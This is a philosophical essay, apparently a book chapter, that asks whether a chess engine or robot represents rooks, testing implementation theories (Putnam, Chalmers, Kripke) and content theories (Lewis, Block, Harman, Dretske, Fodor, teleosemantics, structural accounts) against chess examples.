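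A different commenter offered a physical criterion based on mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. By this criterion, a physical process computes 2 + 3 if you can learn something about the answer by observing the process. The commenter thought this would exclude contrived interpretations, such as a scheme for reading sums into the random movements of molecules. You would have to work out the answers yourself to construct the scheme, so you would learn nothing new by looking at the molecules.

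But mutual information is defined only between variables, as someone soon objected. Calculating it requires first deciding which physical conditions count as which values, and a suitable choice can produce almost any result. The commenter who had proposed the criterion replied that it was relative to what the observer already knew, and accepted that whether a process contains a computation would then depend on the observer. Such an account doesn't characterise computation physically until it includes a physical description of observers and what they know.

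The commenters didn't raise a further problem, which is that mutual information stays the same when the values of a variable are relabelled one-to-one. A program's states therefore carry exactly as much information about the number game as about noughts and crosses. The criterion might exclude the molecules, but it can't settle which of two games with the same structure the program is playing.

Someone else in the discussion imagined two four-year-olds who find a chess set and happen to take turns and make only legal moves until they get bored. The children aren't playing chess, but two incompetent adults who break the rules on a quarter of their moves are. Another commenter said the difference lies in what causes the moves, since the adults would have moved differently if the rules had been different and the children wouldn't have.

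Like the adults, Deep Blue would make different moves if the rules in its program changed. But if the chess federation changed the official rules, the machine would, like the children, carry on as before until a programmer intervened. The causal explanation therefore depends on how the rules got into the program, a part of the machine's history that its state-transition diagram leaves out.

### Putnam's rock

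The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave a precise form to the suspicion that a clever enough scheme can find any computation anywhere. In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), he argued that every ordinary open system implements every finite automaton. An open system is one that its surroundings can affect, such as a rock. A finite automaton is an abstract machine with a limited number of states and rules for which state follows which. A physical system implements an automaton when it carries that automaton out. In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Chalmers (1996) sets out the construction behind Putnam's argument.

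1. Take a rock and watch it from 12:00 to 12:07. Divide the period into seven one-minute intervals.
2. Assume that the rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice. Putnam's reason is that radiation and gravity from natural clocks are always affecting it. The collection of states it passes through in the first minute, s1, therefore has no member in common with the collections for the other minutes, s2 to s7.
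3. Choose an automaton. Putnam's alternates between two states, A and B, so in seven steps it goes through ABABABA.
4. Define a physical state *a*, which the rock is in whenever it is in s1, s3, s5 or s7. Define another, *b*, which it is in whenever it is in s2, s4 or s6.
5. Let *a* count as A and *b* count as B. The rock has now gone through ABABABA.

Instead of A and B, the states s1 to s7 can be matched to seven successive states of a chess engine's memory as it works out that a rook should go from a1 to d1. Under this mapping, the rock has gone through the engine's calculation, and some condition of the rock during the first minute counted as "white rook on a1". If this is all it takes to implement a program, having the right program can't explain why an engine represents rooks and a rock doesn't.

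### Chalmers's reply

Chalmers objects that a system implements an automaton only if it follows the automaton's rules in every case, including cases that never arise. When the rules say that B follows A, the system must be one that *would* go into *b* whenever it was in *a*, however it came to be in *a*. The rock doesn't meet this requirement, because it merely happened to go from *a* to *b* on one occasion. If the sun had come out at 12:03, the rock might have gone into some state that isn't part of *b*. Chalmers doesn't rely on the objection that "s1 or s3 or s5 or s7" isn't a genuine physical state, because he sees no objective way to separate natural states from unnatural ones.

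The rules of an automaton also cover transitions that don't occur on a particular run. If the rook had been on b1, the engine would have gone through different states and perhaps chosen a different move. Putnam matched the rock only to the trace of one run, and nothing in the rock corresponds to the automaton's other transitions.

Chalmers then shows that Putnam's argument is easy to repair for very simple automata, those with no input. Suppose an object has one part that reliably goes through a fixed sequence of states (a clock) and another that stays in whatever position it is put (a dial). The clock makes the transitions reliable, and the dial's spare positions provide states to match those the automaton never reached in the actual run. Any object with both parts implements every automaton of this kind. Chalmers concludes that such automata are too trivial to describe a mind, because each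 state has only one possible successor.

A chess engine receives its opponent's moves as input, so its states can branch. A further repair deals with this if the object also records every input it receives. Any system with a dial and such a record implements every automaton that has the same input and output. Suppose a tablebase program and a searching engine give the same reply in every position of an ending. With a dial and a list of the moves it had received, the tablebase program would count as implementing the engine. Its internal workings would then make no difference, although the previous section's case against the tablebase rested entirely on them.

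Chalmers's remedy is to describe a machine's state as a list of parts that can vary independently. In this model, which he calls a combinatorial state automaton, rules determine each part's next value from the current values of the others. A physical system implements the automaton only if a distinct physical region corresponds to each part and the regions affect one another as the rules require, for every possible combination of values. Shannon's board fits this description well. Changing only the number stored for d1 to 4 will make the rook subprogram list a different set of moves.

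A rock can't meet this condition. Chalmers admits that an imaginary object still could, if each of its parts kept a complete record of all the parts at every step. But an object with three parts would triple in size at every step, and after 100 steps would be about 5 × 10^47 times its original size. An object with 64 parts, one for each square, would grow by a factor of about 10^18 in ten steps. No such object will ever exist, though Chalmers thinks a perfect definition would exclude it in principle too.

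He also worries that his condition is too strict. Computers often move data around in memory, so the place for d1 may not stay in one physical region. He suggests allowing for this by including the pointers that track where the data are. This seems reasonable, since the pointers are physical too and the program can't find the data without them.

Mark Bishop, a critic of the idea that computation is enough for consciousness, replied in *Counterfactuals cannot count* (2002) that what a machine would have done can't matter in this way. In one of his arguments, as explained by a blogger who writes as Disagreeable Me, we start with a robot controlled by a program. For one particular run, we replace the program's choices, one at a time, with fixed instructions to do what it was going to do anyway. By the end, the robot is following a script, but its behavior on that run is the same, so it is hard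 to say when its consciousness would have faded.

This argument does little to show that a machine lacks concepts, whatever its force about consciousness. A concept lets its possessor think many different thoughts, so having one depends partly on what the possessor could have thought in other circumstances. An engine reduced to a script for a single game would go wrong as soon as its opponent played an unexpected move. It would have gradually lost the ability to deal with rooks as each choice disappeared, and losing an ability gradually is not puzzling.

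### What the reply leaves standing

Chalmers's reply defeats the claim that every object implements every program. It does not answer Fodor's example or the number game, because two programs with the same structure set the same conditions on what would happen in other circumstances and how the parts interact. If "rook on a1" and "tanks at the crossroads" play the same role in the two programs, a machine that implements one implements the other. Chalmers's conditions determine which automaton a machine implements, but an automaton's states are not in themselves about anything. The objection from the symmetries of chess remains for the same reason.

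A single electronic component can be described as computing two different functions. Disagreeable Me mentions that Bishop used the truth table for "and", in which the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1. Suppose a component gives a high voltage only when both its inputs are high. It computes "and" if high voltage means 1, but "or" if high voltage means 0, since its output is then 0 only when both inputs are 0. Both descriptions hold for every possible input, not just for the inputs in one run.

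Chalmers accepts that most physical systems implement more than one automaton. He thinks this is harmless because whether a system implements any particular automaton is still an objective question. The philosopher Shagrir argues that the available theories of implementation, including Chalmers's, are consistent with a physically possible system that implements several different complex automata at once. If implementing the right automaton were enough for a mind, such a system might have several minds. Likewise, one machine might have the concept of a rook under one description of its workings and a quite different concept under another.

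These surviving cases don't establish the second premise of the argument from indeterminacy, because they compare only the insides of machines. The physical facts also include what a machine is connected to and what shaped it. A computer attached to a chessboard differs physically from one that receives reports from a battlefield, even if their circuits are identical.

The rook may also be less vulnerable than most things to reinterpretation. Tanks in a simulation are not rooks, even if they move like rooks. But suppose the other interpretation is a game with the same structure as chess, but its pieces have different names and are made of bottle tops. Many people would say that this game is chess, and that the piece that moves like a rook is a rook. If so, failing to distinguish between the two games would not be a failure to represent rooks.

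### A machine that can break down

Chalmers's conditions depend on what a machine would do, but real machines break down. Chalmers suggests in passing that his conditions might need to hold only in most situations, or only outside extraordinary circumstances. The philosopher Saul Kripke raised a difficulty about what a machine would do by asking what entitles anyone to set some of its behaviour aside as a breakdown.

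Kripke's best-known example is an arithmetical operation called quus, which gives the same result as plus when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Feser (2012) explains in *Kripke contra computationalism* that a machine's past outputs can't show that it is adding rather than "quadding", because it might print 5 when given numbers larger than any it has handled. We would want to call that a malfunction, but it is one only if the machine is running a program for addition. If it is running a program for quaddition, 5 is the right answer. So we can't work out which program the machine is running from its outputs, because we must already know the program to tell which outputs are malfunctions.

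A chess version would use a piece called a quook, which moves like a rook in every position the machine ever examines and like a bishop in all the others. An engine that examined 100 million positions a second for a century would cover fewer than one in 10^25 of the positions that Shannon estimated for chess. The obvious response is that the machine *would* treat the piece as a rook in the remaining positions too. But a worn or overheated machine might do anything, and excluding such machines seems to rely again on the idea of a breakdown.

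Philosophers disagree about how serious this problem is. In *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, Stabler (1987) argued that a very minor addition to the standard account of computing avoids the circularity. In *Kripke on Functionalism*, Burgess (2016) reconstructed Kripke's largely unpublished views from a transcript of a 1984 lecture and still found some questions unresolved.

The doubt about unexamined cases is weaker for rooks than for addition. There are infinitely many sums, so no machine could work through them all. But Shannon's rook subprogram reads only the 14 other squares on the rook's rank and file, and it only matters whether each is empty, holds a friendly piece or holds an enemy piece. This gives 3^14, or 4,782,969, arrangements for each of the 64 squares the rook might stand on, or about 306 million in total, which an ordinary computer could check in minutes. After that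 check, the quook could differ from the rook only in response to something the subprogram never reads.

The doubt about breakdowns is harder to remove. Suppose the check finds one arrangement in which a stuck memory cell always makes the subprogram leave out a legal move. The usual interpretation is that the machine represents rooks and has a fault, but it could also be working perfectly and representing a piece whose rule has one strange exception. A description of the cells and their effects on one another fits both interpretations. Preferring the simpler rule doesn't settle the matter, since people deliberately build machines to follow rules with strange exceptions, such as castling. An engineer would settle it by looking at the design or at another copy of the machine, and so would rely on facts about where the machine came from.

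## The rook concept as a functional role

Functionalism is the view that a mental state is the kind of state it is because of what it does. A functionalist would say that a state of a machine is its concept of a rook if it has the right causes, effects and links to the machine's other states, whatever it is made of. Conceptual role semantics is a related theory of content. All its versions hold that an item's content lies in how a system uses it, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics*.

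Explaining the concept of a rook by what it does in a chess program risks circularity. The natural explanation is that the concept leads the program to judge that a square is under attack, or to expect a capture. But "judge" and "expect" are mental terms too, and an explanation of what the program judges would probably mention rooks again. The philosopher David Lewis described a general way to avoid this circularity.

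### Lewis's detective

In *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, Lewis (1972) imagines a detective who gathers everyone in a drawing room and reconstructs a murder. The detective says that X, Y and Z conspired to kill Mr Body, that X had been Body's partner in the gold fields of Uganda, that Y set a time bomb in the attic, that X gave Z a lead pipe in the billiard room, and so on. He never explains who X, Y and Z are, but his listeners can follow him because they know all the other words and he tells them what each of the three did.

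He could have told the same story without the names by starting with "There are three people such that..." This version, called a Ramsey sentence after the philosopher Frank Ramsey, explains the evidence equally well. If the listeners learn that the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, in that order, and of no other three people, they have to conclude that X is Plum.

Lewis thinks the names of mental states work like X, Y and Z. The "story" that gives them their meaning is everything people commonly know about how mental states interact with one another, with stimuli and with behaviour. We can remove the mental terms from this story by replacing each one with a variable and saying that some set of states fits the whole story. If pain is by definition whatever state has a certain causal role, and scientists find that a particular neural state has that role, then pain is that neural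 state. Lewis allows that a different state may have the role in another species or another person.

### A program with two pieces

The method is easier to see in a very small imaginary program. It controls a board with a pressure sensor and a lamp under each square, and two buttons beside it. To enter a rook, you press the left button and put any object on a square. To enter a bishop, you press the right button instead. The program then lights up every square that a piece attacks. Its memory is a list of records, each pairing two patterns of electric charge.

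With mental and semantic terms allowed, we could say that the left button makes the program represent a rook on a square, that this leads it to represent certain other squares as attacked, and that it then lights them. To remove those terms, let *r*, *b* and *a* replace "the program's symbol for a rook", "its symbol for a bishop" and "its symbol for being attacked". Let *s*1 to *s*64 replace its symbols for the squares. The Ramsey sentence says that there are patterns *r*, *b*, *a* and *s*1 to *s*64 such that:

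1. Pressing the left button and putting an object on square *n* causes a record that pairs *r* with *sn*. With the right button, the record pairs *b* with *sn*.
2. A record that pairs *r* with *sn* causes a record that pairs *a* with *sm*, for every other square *m* on the same file or rank as *n*, unless *r* or *b* is paired with a square in between.
3. A record that pairs *b* with *sn* does the same for squares on the same diagonals.
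4. A record that pairs *a* with *sm* lights the lamp under square *m*.

The sentence mentions only buttons, objects, lamps, patterns and causes. A pattern is the program's rook symbol if it is the *r* in a set of patterns that makes the sentence true. The definitions of *r* and *a* mention each other, but this is harmless because the sentence defines all 67 patterns together. Block says he learned the physics terms "force", "mass" and "energy" in a similar way. Nobody defined them in words he already knew, and he learned them together by using them to solve problems.

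The words that remain must keep their ordinary meanings. In an earlier paper, *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970), Lewis considers a proof that no scientific theory can be true of only one set of things. He replies that the proof depends on reinterpreting some of the old words, which he doesn't allow. "Causes" must likewise keep its ordinary meaning in our sentence, so a rock that merely passes through a convenient series of states doesn't satisfy the sentence.

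Lewis also holds that if two sets of things fit a theory equally well, the theory's new terms name nothing. That seems too strict for machines. If a computer ran our program on two processors for safety, two sets of patterns would fit the theory equally well, so neither would contain a rook symbol. A functionalist could instead require only that at least one set fit the theory.

The four clauses don't exclude a lookup table. Suppose a program's index has one digit for each square, with 0 for empty, 1 for a rook and 2 for a bishop. The table lists which lamps to light for each of the 3^64 (about 3.4 × 10^30) arrangements. A 1 in the place for a1 would then do the job of a record that pairs *r* with a1. We could exclude the table by adding a clause that requires the same mechanism to produce the attack records wherever the rook is.

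Functionalists disagree about whether to add clauses like this. Pelczar argues in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition* that a system's cognitive properties depend only on how its outputs depend on its inputs. He contrasts this with what he calls mainstream functionalism, on which the internal wiring matters too. Anyone who thinks that a perfect endgame tablebase lacks the concept of a rook needs the mainstream version. Our sentence so far describes a symbol for rooks that is useful only for lighting lamps, but they can also add the abilities that philosophers require of concepts, such as recombination and use in general reasoning, since these are causal abilities too.

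Lewis makes some allowance for faults. If a stuck memory cell stops one lamp from lighting, nothing satisfies the sentence exactly. But he says the terms of a slightly mistaken theory name whatever comes nearest to fitting it, if it is near enough and nothing else is equally near. The faulty machine would therefore still have a rook symbol. This doesn't settle whether the missing lamp is a fault or part of the design.

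### Why the rook is easier than water

The Laws of Chess introduce the pieces much as Lewis's detective introduces X, Y and Z. They specify where each piece starts, how it moves and what happens when it captures, and someone could rewrite them to begin "There are six kinds of piece such that...". This account is almost literally true of the names of chess pieces. Lewis admits that nobody ever introduced the names of mental states this way and calls the idea a myth, but he thinks it gets their meanings right.

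Block distinguishes two ways of defining water. We can define it as the colourless, tasteless liquid in lakes and oceans, or as what that liquid really is, H2O. A substance can fit the first definition but not the second, as the philosopher Hilary Putnam showed with Twin Earth, an imaginary planet where a different substance, XYZ, fills the lakes and quenches thirst. When people there think about what they call "water", their thoughts play the same role in their heads as ours do, but they are not thinking about water. Similarly, an animal that looked and behaved like a tiger but turned out to be a reptile wouldn't be a tiger.

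Within chess, a rook is defined entirely by its role, so it has no underlying nature to discover in the way that water was discovered to be H2O. If the people of Twin Earth played by our rules with pieces made of some unknown mineral, scientists could not discover that their rooks were really something else.

The pattern *r* doesn't move along files and ranks as a rook does, so to show that the *concept* of a rook is a role, the argument also needs the program's states to affect one another in a way that matches what the pieces do. Block describes a match of this kind in an adding circuit. Given the symbols "1" and "1", the circuit produces "10", which is binary for 2. It responds only to the physical form of the symbols, but its output represents the sum of the numbers that its inputs represent. Similarly, in our program, a rook on an otherwise empty board causes 14 attack records, one for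 each square the rook could move to.

The number 14 is distinctive. Wherever a rook stands on an empty board, there are seven other squares on its file and seven on its rank. The totals for the other pieces depend on where they are:

| Piece | Fewest squares | Most squares | Average over all 64 squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rook | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Bishop | 7 | 13 | 8.75 |
| Knight | 2 | 8 | 5.25 |
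| King | 3 | 8 | 6.56 |
| Queen | 21 | 27 | 22.75 |

Someone with an engine's unlabeled code could find the symbol for a rook by testing how each piece symbol moves from every square. Pawns, for example, could be ruled out because they never have more than two moves on an empty board. Block makes a similar point about letters. He prints a passage with "%" in place of "e", and readers soon work out which letter it stands for from its role in familiar words.

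The count wouldn't distinguish the rook from an invented piece that could jump to any of 14 scattered squares. Only a test with other pieces in the way would show the difference. The test also has to be on the symbol rather than the code it triggers, because in Shannon's design a queen can use the rook's routine too, but only the number 4 triggers that routine alone.

### How far the role extends

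In our program the role runs from buttons to lamps. In a paper that the University of Hong Kong's *Excerpts of articles on conceptual role semantics* reproduces in part, the philosopher Gilbert Harman argues that a concept's role extends further, to its relations with things in the world, past, present and future. For example, a concept is the concept of red partly because we use it in perceiving red things. He thinks inference matters more for shapes and numbers than for colours, and that the role of logical concepts may lie entirely in reasoning. On this view, a concept is negation if applying it to a thought gives a second thought that is obviously inconsistent with the first and that follows from anything else obviously inconsistent with the first. The rook seems closer to numbers than to colours, because although most players can recognise the piece by sight, blindfold players don't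 need to.

Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, calls Harman's roles "long-armed". He prefers "short-armed" roles, which stop roughly at the skin, and adds a separate factor for what a representation refers to. In his two-factor theory, thoughts about water on Earth and on Twin Earth have the same short-armed role but refer to different things. The theory also suits a program that could be playing either noughts and crosses or a number game. Its states have the same short-armed role in both games, so any difference in what they are about has to come from outside the program.

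Block suspects that his disagreement with Harman may be only verbal. He describes a traveller who lands in a lake on Twin Earth and radios home that he is "surrounded by water". The message seems false because the liquid is XYZ, even though the traveller is now perceiving and dealing with XYZ. To account for this, Harman says that what counts is the substance the traveller normally uses the word for. Block replies that Harman's long-armed roles, which extend into the world, are starting to include a whole theory of reference, and that if they stopped at the skin they would be the same as Block's own short-armed roles.

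Others object to having two factors. Toribio (1997), in *Twin Pleas*, argues that reference and conceptual role can't be treated as completely independent. Rapaport, in *Holism, Conceptual-Role Semantics, and Syntactic Semantics*, defends an account for computers that needs only internal roles. The rook gives both some support. Once it is settled that a program is playing a game and what the rules are, a separate theory of reference has hardly anything left to explain. But Rapaport's internal roles can't by themselves settle whether the program is playing a game if, as Fodor supposed, the same program could be running a war simulation.

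### Which inferences belong to the role

A grandmaster who sees a rook on the seventh rank may conclude that the enemy king is in trouble. A beginner concludes only that the rook can move along the rank. If every inference counts toward a concept's role, the two players have different concepts of a rook. Ciecierski and Grabarczyk describe this problem, the holism objection, as a well-known one for conceptual role semantics: if meaning depends on how a person's beliefs are connected, everyone will end up with their own meanings. Teaching chess would then be hard to explain, because the teacher's remarks about rooks would never mean the same thing to the pupil as to the teacher.

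One reply is to count only some of the inferences. Block calls this molecularism in *Holism, Mental and Semantic*. His example is the view that to chase something is to try to catch it, which people could share while disagreeing about almost everything else. But he doubts that there is a principled way to choose which inferences count for most words. If only the inferences that are true by definition count, "cat" has the same role as "dog", because the differences between the two animals are mostly things we have learned about them.

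This difficulty does not arise for the rook. The Laws of Chess list the rook's moves, and these distinguish it from every other piece. What the grandmaster knows about the seventh rank is not on that list, so she and the beginner can have the same concept and differ only in how much they know about rooks.

A few players don't know the whole list, and here Lewis's method helps. He requires only that most of the common beliefs in a theory be true. Suppose there are five about the rook:

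1. Apart from castling, it moves only along files and ranks.
2. It can go any distance.
3. It cannot jump over pieces.
4. It captures by landing on an enemy piece.
5. It can castle.

A player who has never heard of castling has a state that meets four of the five conditions for a rook concept. But a player's symbols for a bishop and a queen each meet three, so if three were enough, they would also count as symbols for a rook.

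We could require four of the five beliefs, or make the first one compulsory, which Lewis's method also permits. Either rule has an odd result for the beginner who thinks that rooks move diagonally. If she hasn't learned to castle, her states for the rook and the bishop each fit the same three beliefs, so nothing in their internal roles shows which is which. If she does know about castling, she passes the four-out-of-five test despite being wrong about how the rook moves. In both cases, her thoughts seem to be about rooks because of her links to the pieces and to other players, so a short-armed role isn't enough for her.

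Block's own reply to holism is to ask how similar two meanings are instead of whether they are the same. He compares this to replacing plain belief with degrees of belief. A beginner's and a grandmaster's concepts of a rook could then be very similar without being identical. But he doesn't say how to measure the similarity, and he describes his theory as more of a framework than a theory. For the rook, a short list of rules is the better answer to holism, at least for people.

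With machines, we also need a physical difference between rules and strategic advice. Shannon's program has one, because the routine that lists moves determines which positions the search can reach, while the piece values only affect how it ranks them. A network trained on game records might have no such difference, because illegal moves and terrible moves are both rare in its training data, and it could learn to avoid both in the same way.

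Block also leaves open whether a conceptual role should describe how people actually reason or how they ought to. Even strong players sometimes overlook a rook on the far side of the board, and a role based on their actual reasoning would include these oversights. If the role covers only how they ought to reason, a physical account has to explain the "ought", which is the main task for theories based on norms.

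### Five hundred centipawns and open files

Engines usually measure advantage in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. Suppose an engine values a rook at 500, while a human player says that rooks are strong because they control open files. The two may seem to have quite different concepts of a rook.

Neither statement is part of the rules, so someone who accepts the short list can say they share the concept but evaluate the piece differently. Two players who argue about whether a rook is worth five pawns or four and a half must both be thinking about rooks, or they wouldn't be disagreeing.

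An engine that multiplied every piece's value by ten would choose the same moves, so only the ratios between the values can belong to the role, not the rook's value of 500 itself. If bishops and knights count 300 each, both the engine and a human player will usually refuse to swap a rook for a bishop, but will consider swapping it for a bishop and a knight. The engine may also put its rooks on open files without storing any advice to do so, because its search finds better continuations there.

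The engine may follow the advice without believing it. Block discusses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's example of a program that tends to bring its queen out early although it has no rule telling it to. Block denies that the program believes it should do so, at least in the sense of "belief" that explains behaviour, because no such belief causes any of its moves. He imagines a human player who has the same habit, is horrified when someone points it out, and changes her strategy. Similarly, a player who says that rooks belong on open files can notice an exception and think again, but the engine can't do this with a habit it doesn't represent. This large difference in what each can do with the concept has little to do with the figure of 500.

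Differences in how players get information about the board are easier to dismiss. A blind player who feels the pieces and a sighted player who looks at them can both have the concept of a rook. Fodor raised a similar case, about blind and sighted people thinking of water, as a problem for conceptual roles. Block replied that what these thinkers mainly share is reference to the same stuff. With a rook, the role alone can explain what the two players share.

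### Concepts outside games

The features that make the rook a good case for functionalism also make it unusual. The textbook chapter *Four Challenges to Functionalism* discusses a version of Searle's Chinese Room in which a man called Tex uses a rulebook. It argues that Tex and the rulebook together don't understand even the Chinese word for "book", because they respond only to words and never to books. It concludes that if the room instead controls a robot that deals with the world as a Chinese speaker would, the whole system does understand.

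A chess engine that receives moves as text is in a better position than Tex's room, because in online chess a typed "Rd1" is a rook move, whereas the word "book" is not a book. The engine takes part in the game itself, so it needs no robot arm to deal with rooks.

Some concepts outside games are also concepts of roles. A debt, for instance, can exist as a handshake or an entry in a bank's computer. But we can write out a rook's role in full, because everything it can do by the rules leads only to another position or to the end of the game. Debts can lead to lawsuits, ruined friendships and changes of government, and no one could list everything in the role of a debt or say exactly where it stops.

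Even the concepts of numbers, which seem most like the concept of a rook, need some connection to the world. Block notes that if we took "1" to mean 2, "2" to mean 4, and so on, and reinterpreted the operations to match, all the usual arithmetic would still be true. A functionalist can answer that people say "two cats" when they see a pair of cats, so a number concept's role has to include counting things as well as calculating.

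Concepts of tigers and people may depend mostly on connections outside the head. Block points out that he could refer to Aristotle after overhearing a conversation about him, even if he misunderstood it and came to believe mostly false things about him. The role of "Aristotle" in his reasoning would then fit some other philosopher better, or nobody. A chain of causes running back through other speakers connects his thoughts to Aristotle.

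## The rook concept as a matter of causes, history and structure

If a chain of causes can connect a person's thoughts to Aristotle, causes might also connect a machine's internal state to rooks. Several theories of content hold that what a state represents depends on facts beyond the machine's present circuitry, such as what triggers the state, how it arose and what it resembles. These are all physical facts, so they could settle questions that the circuitry alone does not, such as whether a program is playing chess or simulating a war. Each theory also has to explain how a state can be wrong, and a robot that makes occasional mistakes is a good test of that explanation.

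Suppose a chess robot has a camera and a detector that examines one square at a time. An internal state, R, comes on when the detector classifies a square as holding a white rook. At the start of a game, white rooks occupy 2 of the 64 squares, or 1 in 32. R comes on for 99% of the squares that hold a white rook and 0.1% of those that don't. If the detector examines 32,000 squares with the same proportion of white rooks, R comes on for 990 of the 1,000 that hold one and 31 of the 31,000 that don't. So when R comes on, the probability that a white rook is there is 990/1,021, or about 0.97.

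This figure depends on the game as well as the detector. It falls to about 0.94 when White has only one rook left, and to zero when White has none.

### What R carries information about

The philosopher Fred Dretske based content on information. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026) says that, for Dretske, a state carries the information that something is so only if the probability of its being so is 1, given the state and certain background conditions. By this standard, R doesn't carry the information that a white rook is present, because the probability is only 0.97. At most, it carries the information that either a white rook or one of the other things that turn R on is present. R could never be wrong about that, because it includes every case the detector mistakes for a white rook.

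Other philosophers require only that the state raise the probability. R does this easily, raising it from about 0.03 to 0.97. But R also raises the probability that there is a small tower on the square, and that a certain pattern of light is reaching the camera. Fodor called this kind of difficulty the disjunction problem. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, illustrate it with a brain state that dogs normally cause but a horse can also cause in poor light. Correlation alone doesn't explain why the state represents a dog and is therefore wrong when a horse causes it.

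Dretske's answer was that a state represents whatever it carried information about at the end of the system's learning period, even if it later becomes less reliable. Engineers might spend a week in a bright room adjusting the detector until R comes on only for white rooks. If a white bishop in dim light turns R on a month later, R misrepresents the bishop as a white rook.

But the same bishop would also have turned R on during that week if anyone had dimmed the lights. We could treat bright light as a background condition, but then we would have to justify that choice in physical terms, and not just by pointing out that R gets things right in bright light.

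### Asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own theory doesn't need a learning period. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain it, a concept is about a kind of object if such objects cause it in a lawlike way and other things cause it only because those objects do. A mule painted to look like a zebra can make someone think "zebra", but only because zebras have that effect. The dependence is asymmetric, since zebras would still have that effect even if painted mules didn't.

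Bishops in dim light seem to fit this pattern. They turn R on because they look like rooks, and engineers could correct the mistake without changing R's response to rooks. But if the detector stopped responding to rooks, dimly lit bishops would probably stop turning it on as well. So R represents rooks and misrepresents the bishops. This doesn't require R to be very reliable, so a robot with a much worse detector could also represent rooks.

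But rooks activate R only because they look like small towers. If a chess club replaced its rooks with bottle tops, R would not respond to the bottle tops but would still respond to any tower left on the board. By Fodor's test, R is therefore about towers. A human player, however, would soon treat the bottle tops as rooks and ignore a tower left on the board as an ornament. Her response to towers depends on their being rooks, so by the same test her concept is about rooks.

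### What the state is for

Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed theories, called teleosemantics, that base content on function. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) explains the idea of function these theories use. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because past hearts helped animals survive and reproduce by pumping blood. In the same way, some neurons in the visual system have the function of detecting edges. If one of them fires when there is no edge, it is malfunctioning, and that malfunction is a misrepresentation.

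On this account, R represents rooks if it carries information about them, selection or learning preserved it for that reason, and the robot uses it accordingly. R doesn't have to be right most of the time. A state that warns an animal of predators may give many false alarms and still have the function of detecting predators, because a single miss could be fatal.

History also helps determine whether the rook routine is faulty when a stuck memory cell makes it omit a legal move. The routine's present workings don't settle this, but if its function is to list a rook's moves, it is faulty. An engineer who checks the original design is then looking at some of the facts that make the omission a fault.

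Philosophers who agree that function matters still disagree about what a given state represents. Toads have perceptual states that respond to small, dark, moving objects, and these states helped their ancestors catch flies. Goldstein and Levinstein report that Neander takes the states to represent small, dark, moving objects. Shea's 2018 book *Representation in Cognitive Science* discusses a similar case, in which a frog snaps at little black things. The habit persisted because those things tended to be flies, or nutritious, so he counts it as a failure when the frog catches something else. A follower of Neander might say that R represents small towers. On Shea's approach, it represents pieces that move as rooks do, because treating towers as rooks helps the robot only when they are rooks.

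Another objection comes from *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026), which argues that teleosemantics explains what a state represents within an organised system but takes for granted the organised use that gives the state a function. This is a serious gap in an explanation of how representation first arose. It matters less for a chess robot, because we can describe the organisation in causal terms: R changes a number in memory, the search reads the number, and the arm moves a piece.

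### Structure that the robot uses

A map represents a town partly because the relations between points on the paper match relations between places in the town. The robot's memory matches the chessboard in a similar way. If the memory has a rook on a1 and nothing on b1, c1 or d1, the rook routine can get from the entry for a1 to the entry for d1, and a real rook can move from a1 to d1.

Matches between a system's internal structure and a structure outside it are too common to be enough for representation by themselves. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, follows Shea in requiring that the system also exploit the match. This means that the system's processing must be sensitive to the internal structure, and its success must depend on how well that structure matches the outside one.

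The sensitivity condition rules out accidental features of the hardware. Memory cells that record more valuable pieces might happen to be warmer, but the program doesn't respond to their temperature. The success condition rules out accidental matches with unrelated things. Williams imagines that distances in a frog's neural activity happen to match distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy. That match doesn't explain any of the frog's success. The robot's record could also match some arrangement of asteroids, but the robot would play just as well if the asteroids moved.

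The robot's success also depends on matching its record to the correct sides of the board. If we ignore castling, the record fits the mirror image of the board just as well, but the robot's arm has to reach for a1, not h1. If someone nudges the rook to b1 and the camera doesn't detect it, the arm closes on nothing at a1. The mismatch between record and board explains the failure and, on this account, makes the record wrong.

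While the robot is thinking, its search may write "white rook on d8" into memory when the only white rook is on a1. If this state were simply a report about the board, the search would produce thousands of errors a second. The philosopher Robert Cummins, another defender of structural accounts, separates a representation's content from its target in *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes* (1996). The target is whatever the system applies the representation to on a particular occasion. Here the content is a position with a rook on d8, and the target is the position that would arise after certain moves. The representation is in error only if its content doesn't fit its target. If the robot used the same representation to guide its arm now, the target would be the present position, and the representation would be wrong.

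In a chess program, a representation's target depends on which part of the program is using it. The camera updates one record, and the arm acts on it. The search makes temporary copies and overwrites them. Causal theories have more difficulty with these copies, because no rook on d8 caused the copy that shows one there.

### An upturned rook

Nikolay Noritsyn and Bator Sambuev tied for first place in the 2017 Canadian Championship and were still level after five playoff games. In the blitz game that followed, Noritsyn promoted a pawn, couldn't find a queen, and put an upside-down rook on the board instead. According to *the curse of upside down rook* (2017), the chief arbiter stopped the clock and made sure the piece was a correctly placed rook. Sambuev later promoted a pawn to a queen and won.

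Gserper explains in *Do You Know How To Promote A Pawn?* that, under FIDE's rules, a player who has no queen available when promoting a pawn must stop the clocks and ask the arbiter for help. US Chess, unlike FIDE, would have counted the upturned rook as a queen.

Suppose our robot is playing Black. Its opponent promotes a pawn on d8 and puts down an upturned rook as a second queen. The detector responds to the familiar outline, R comes on, and the robot records a rook on d8. It then leaves a knight undefended on g5, where a queen on d8 could capture it along the diagonal but a rook could not.

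Under FIDE's rules the piece is a rook, so the robot is right and its opponent has made a mistake. Under US Chess rules the robot is about to lose a knight. The theories disagree about whether R is wrong in that case:

| Account | What R is about | Is R wrong under US Chess rules? |
|---|---|---|
| Information (Dretske) | Towers or rooks, which always went together during learning | No clear answer |
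| Asymmetric dependence (Fodor) | Small towers | No |
| Function (Neander's approach) | Small towers | No |
| Function (Shea's approach) | Pieces that move as rooks do | Yes |
| Exploited structure | A position with a piece on d8 that moves as a rook does | Yes |
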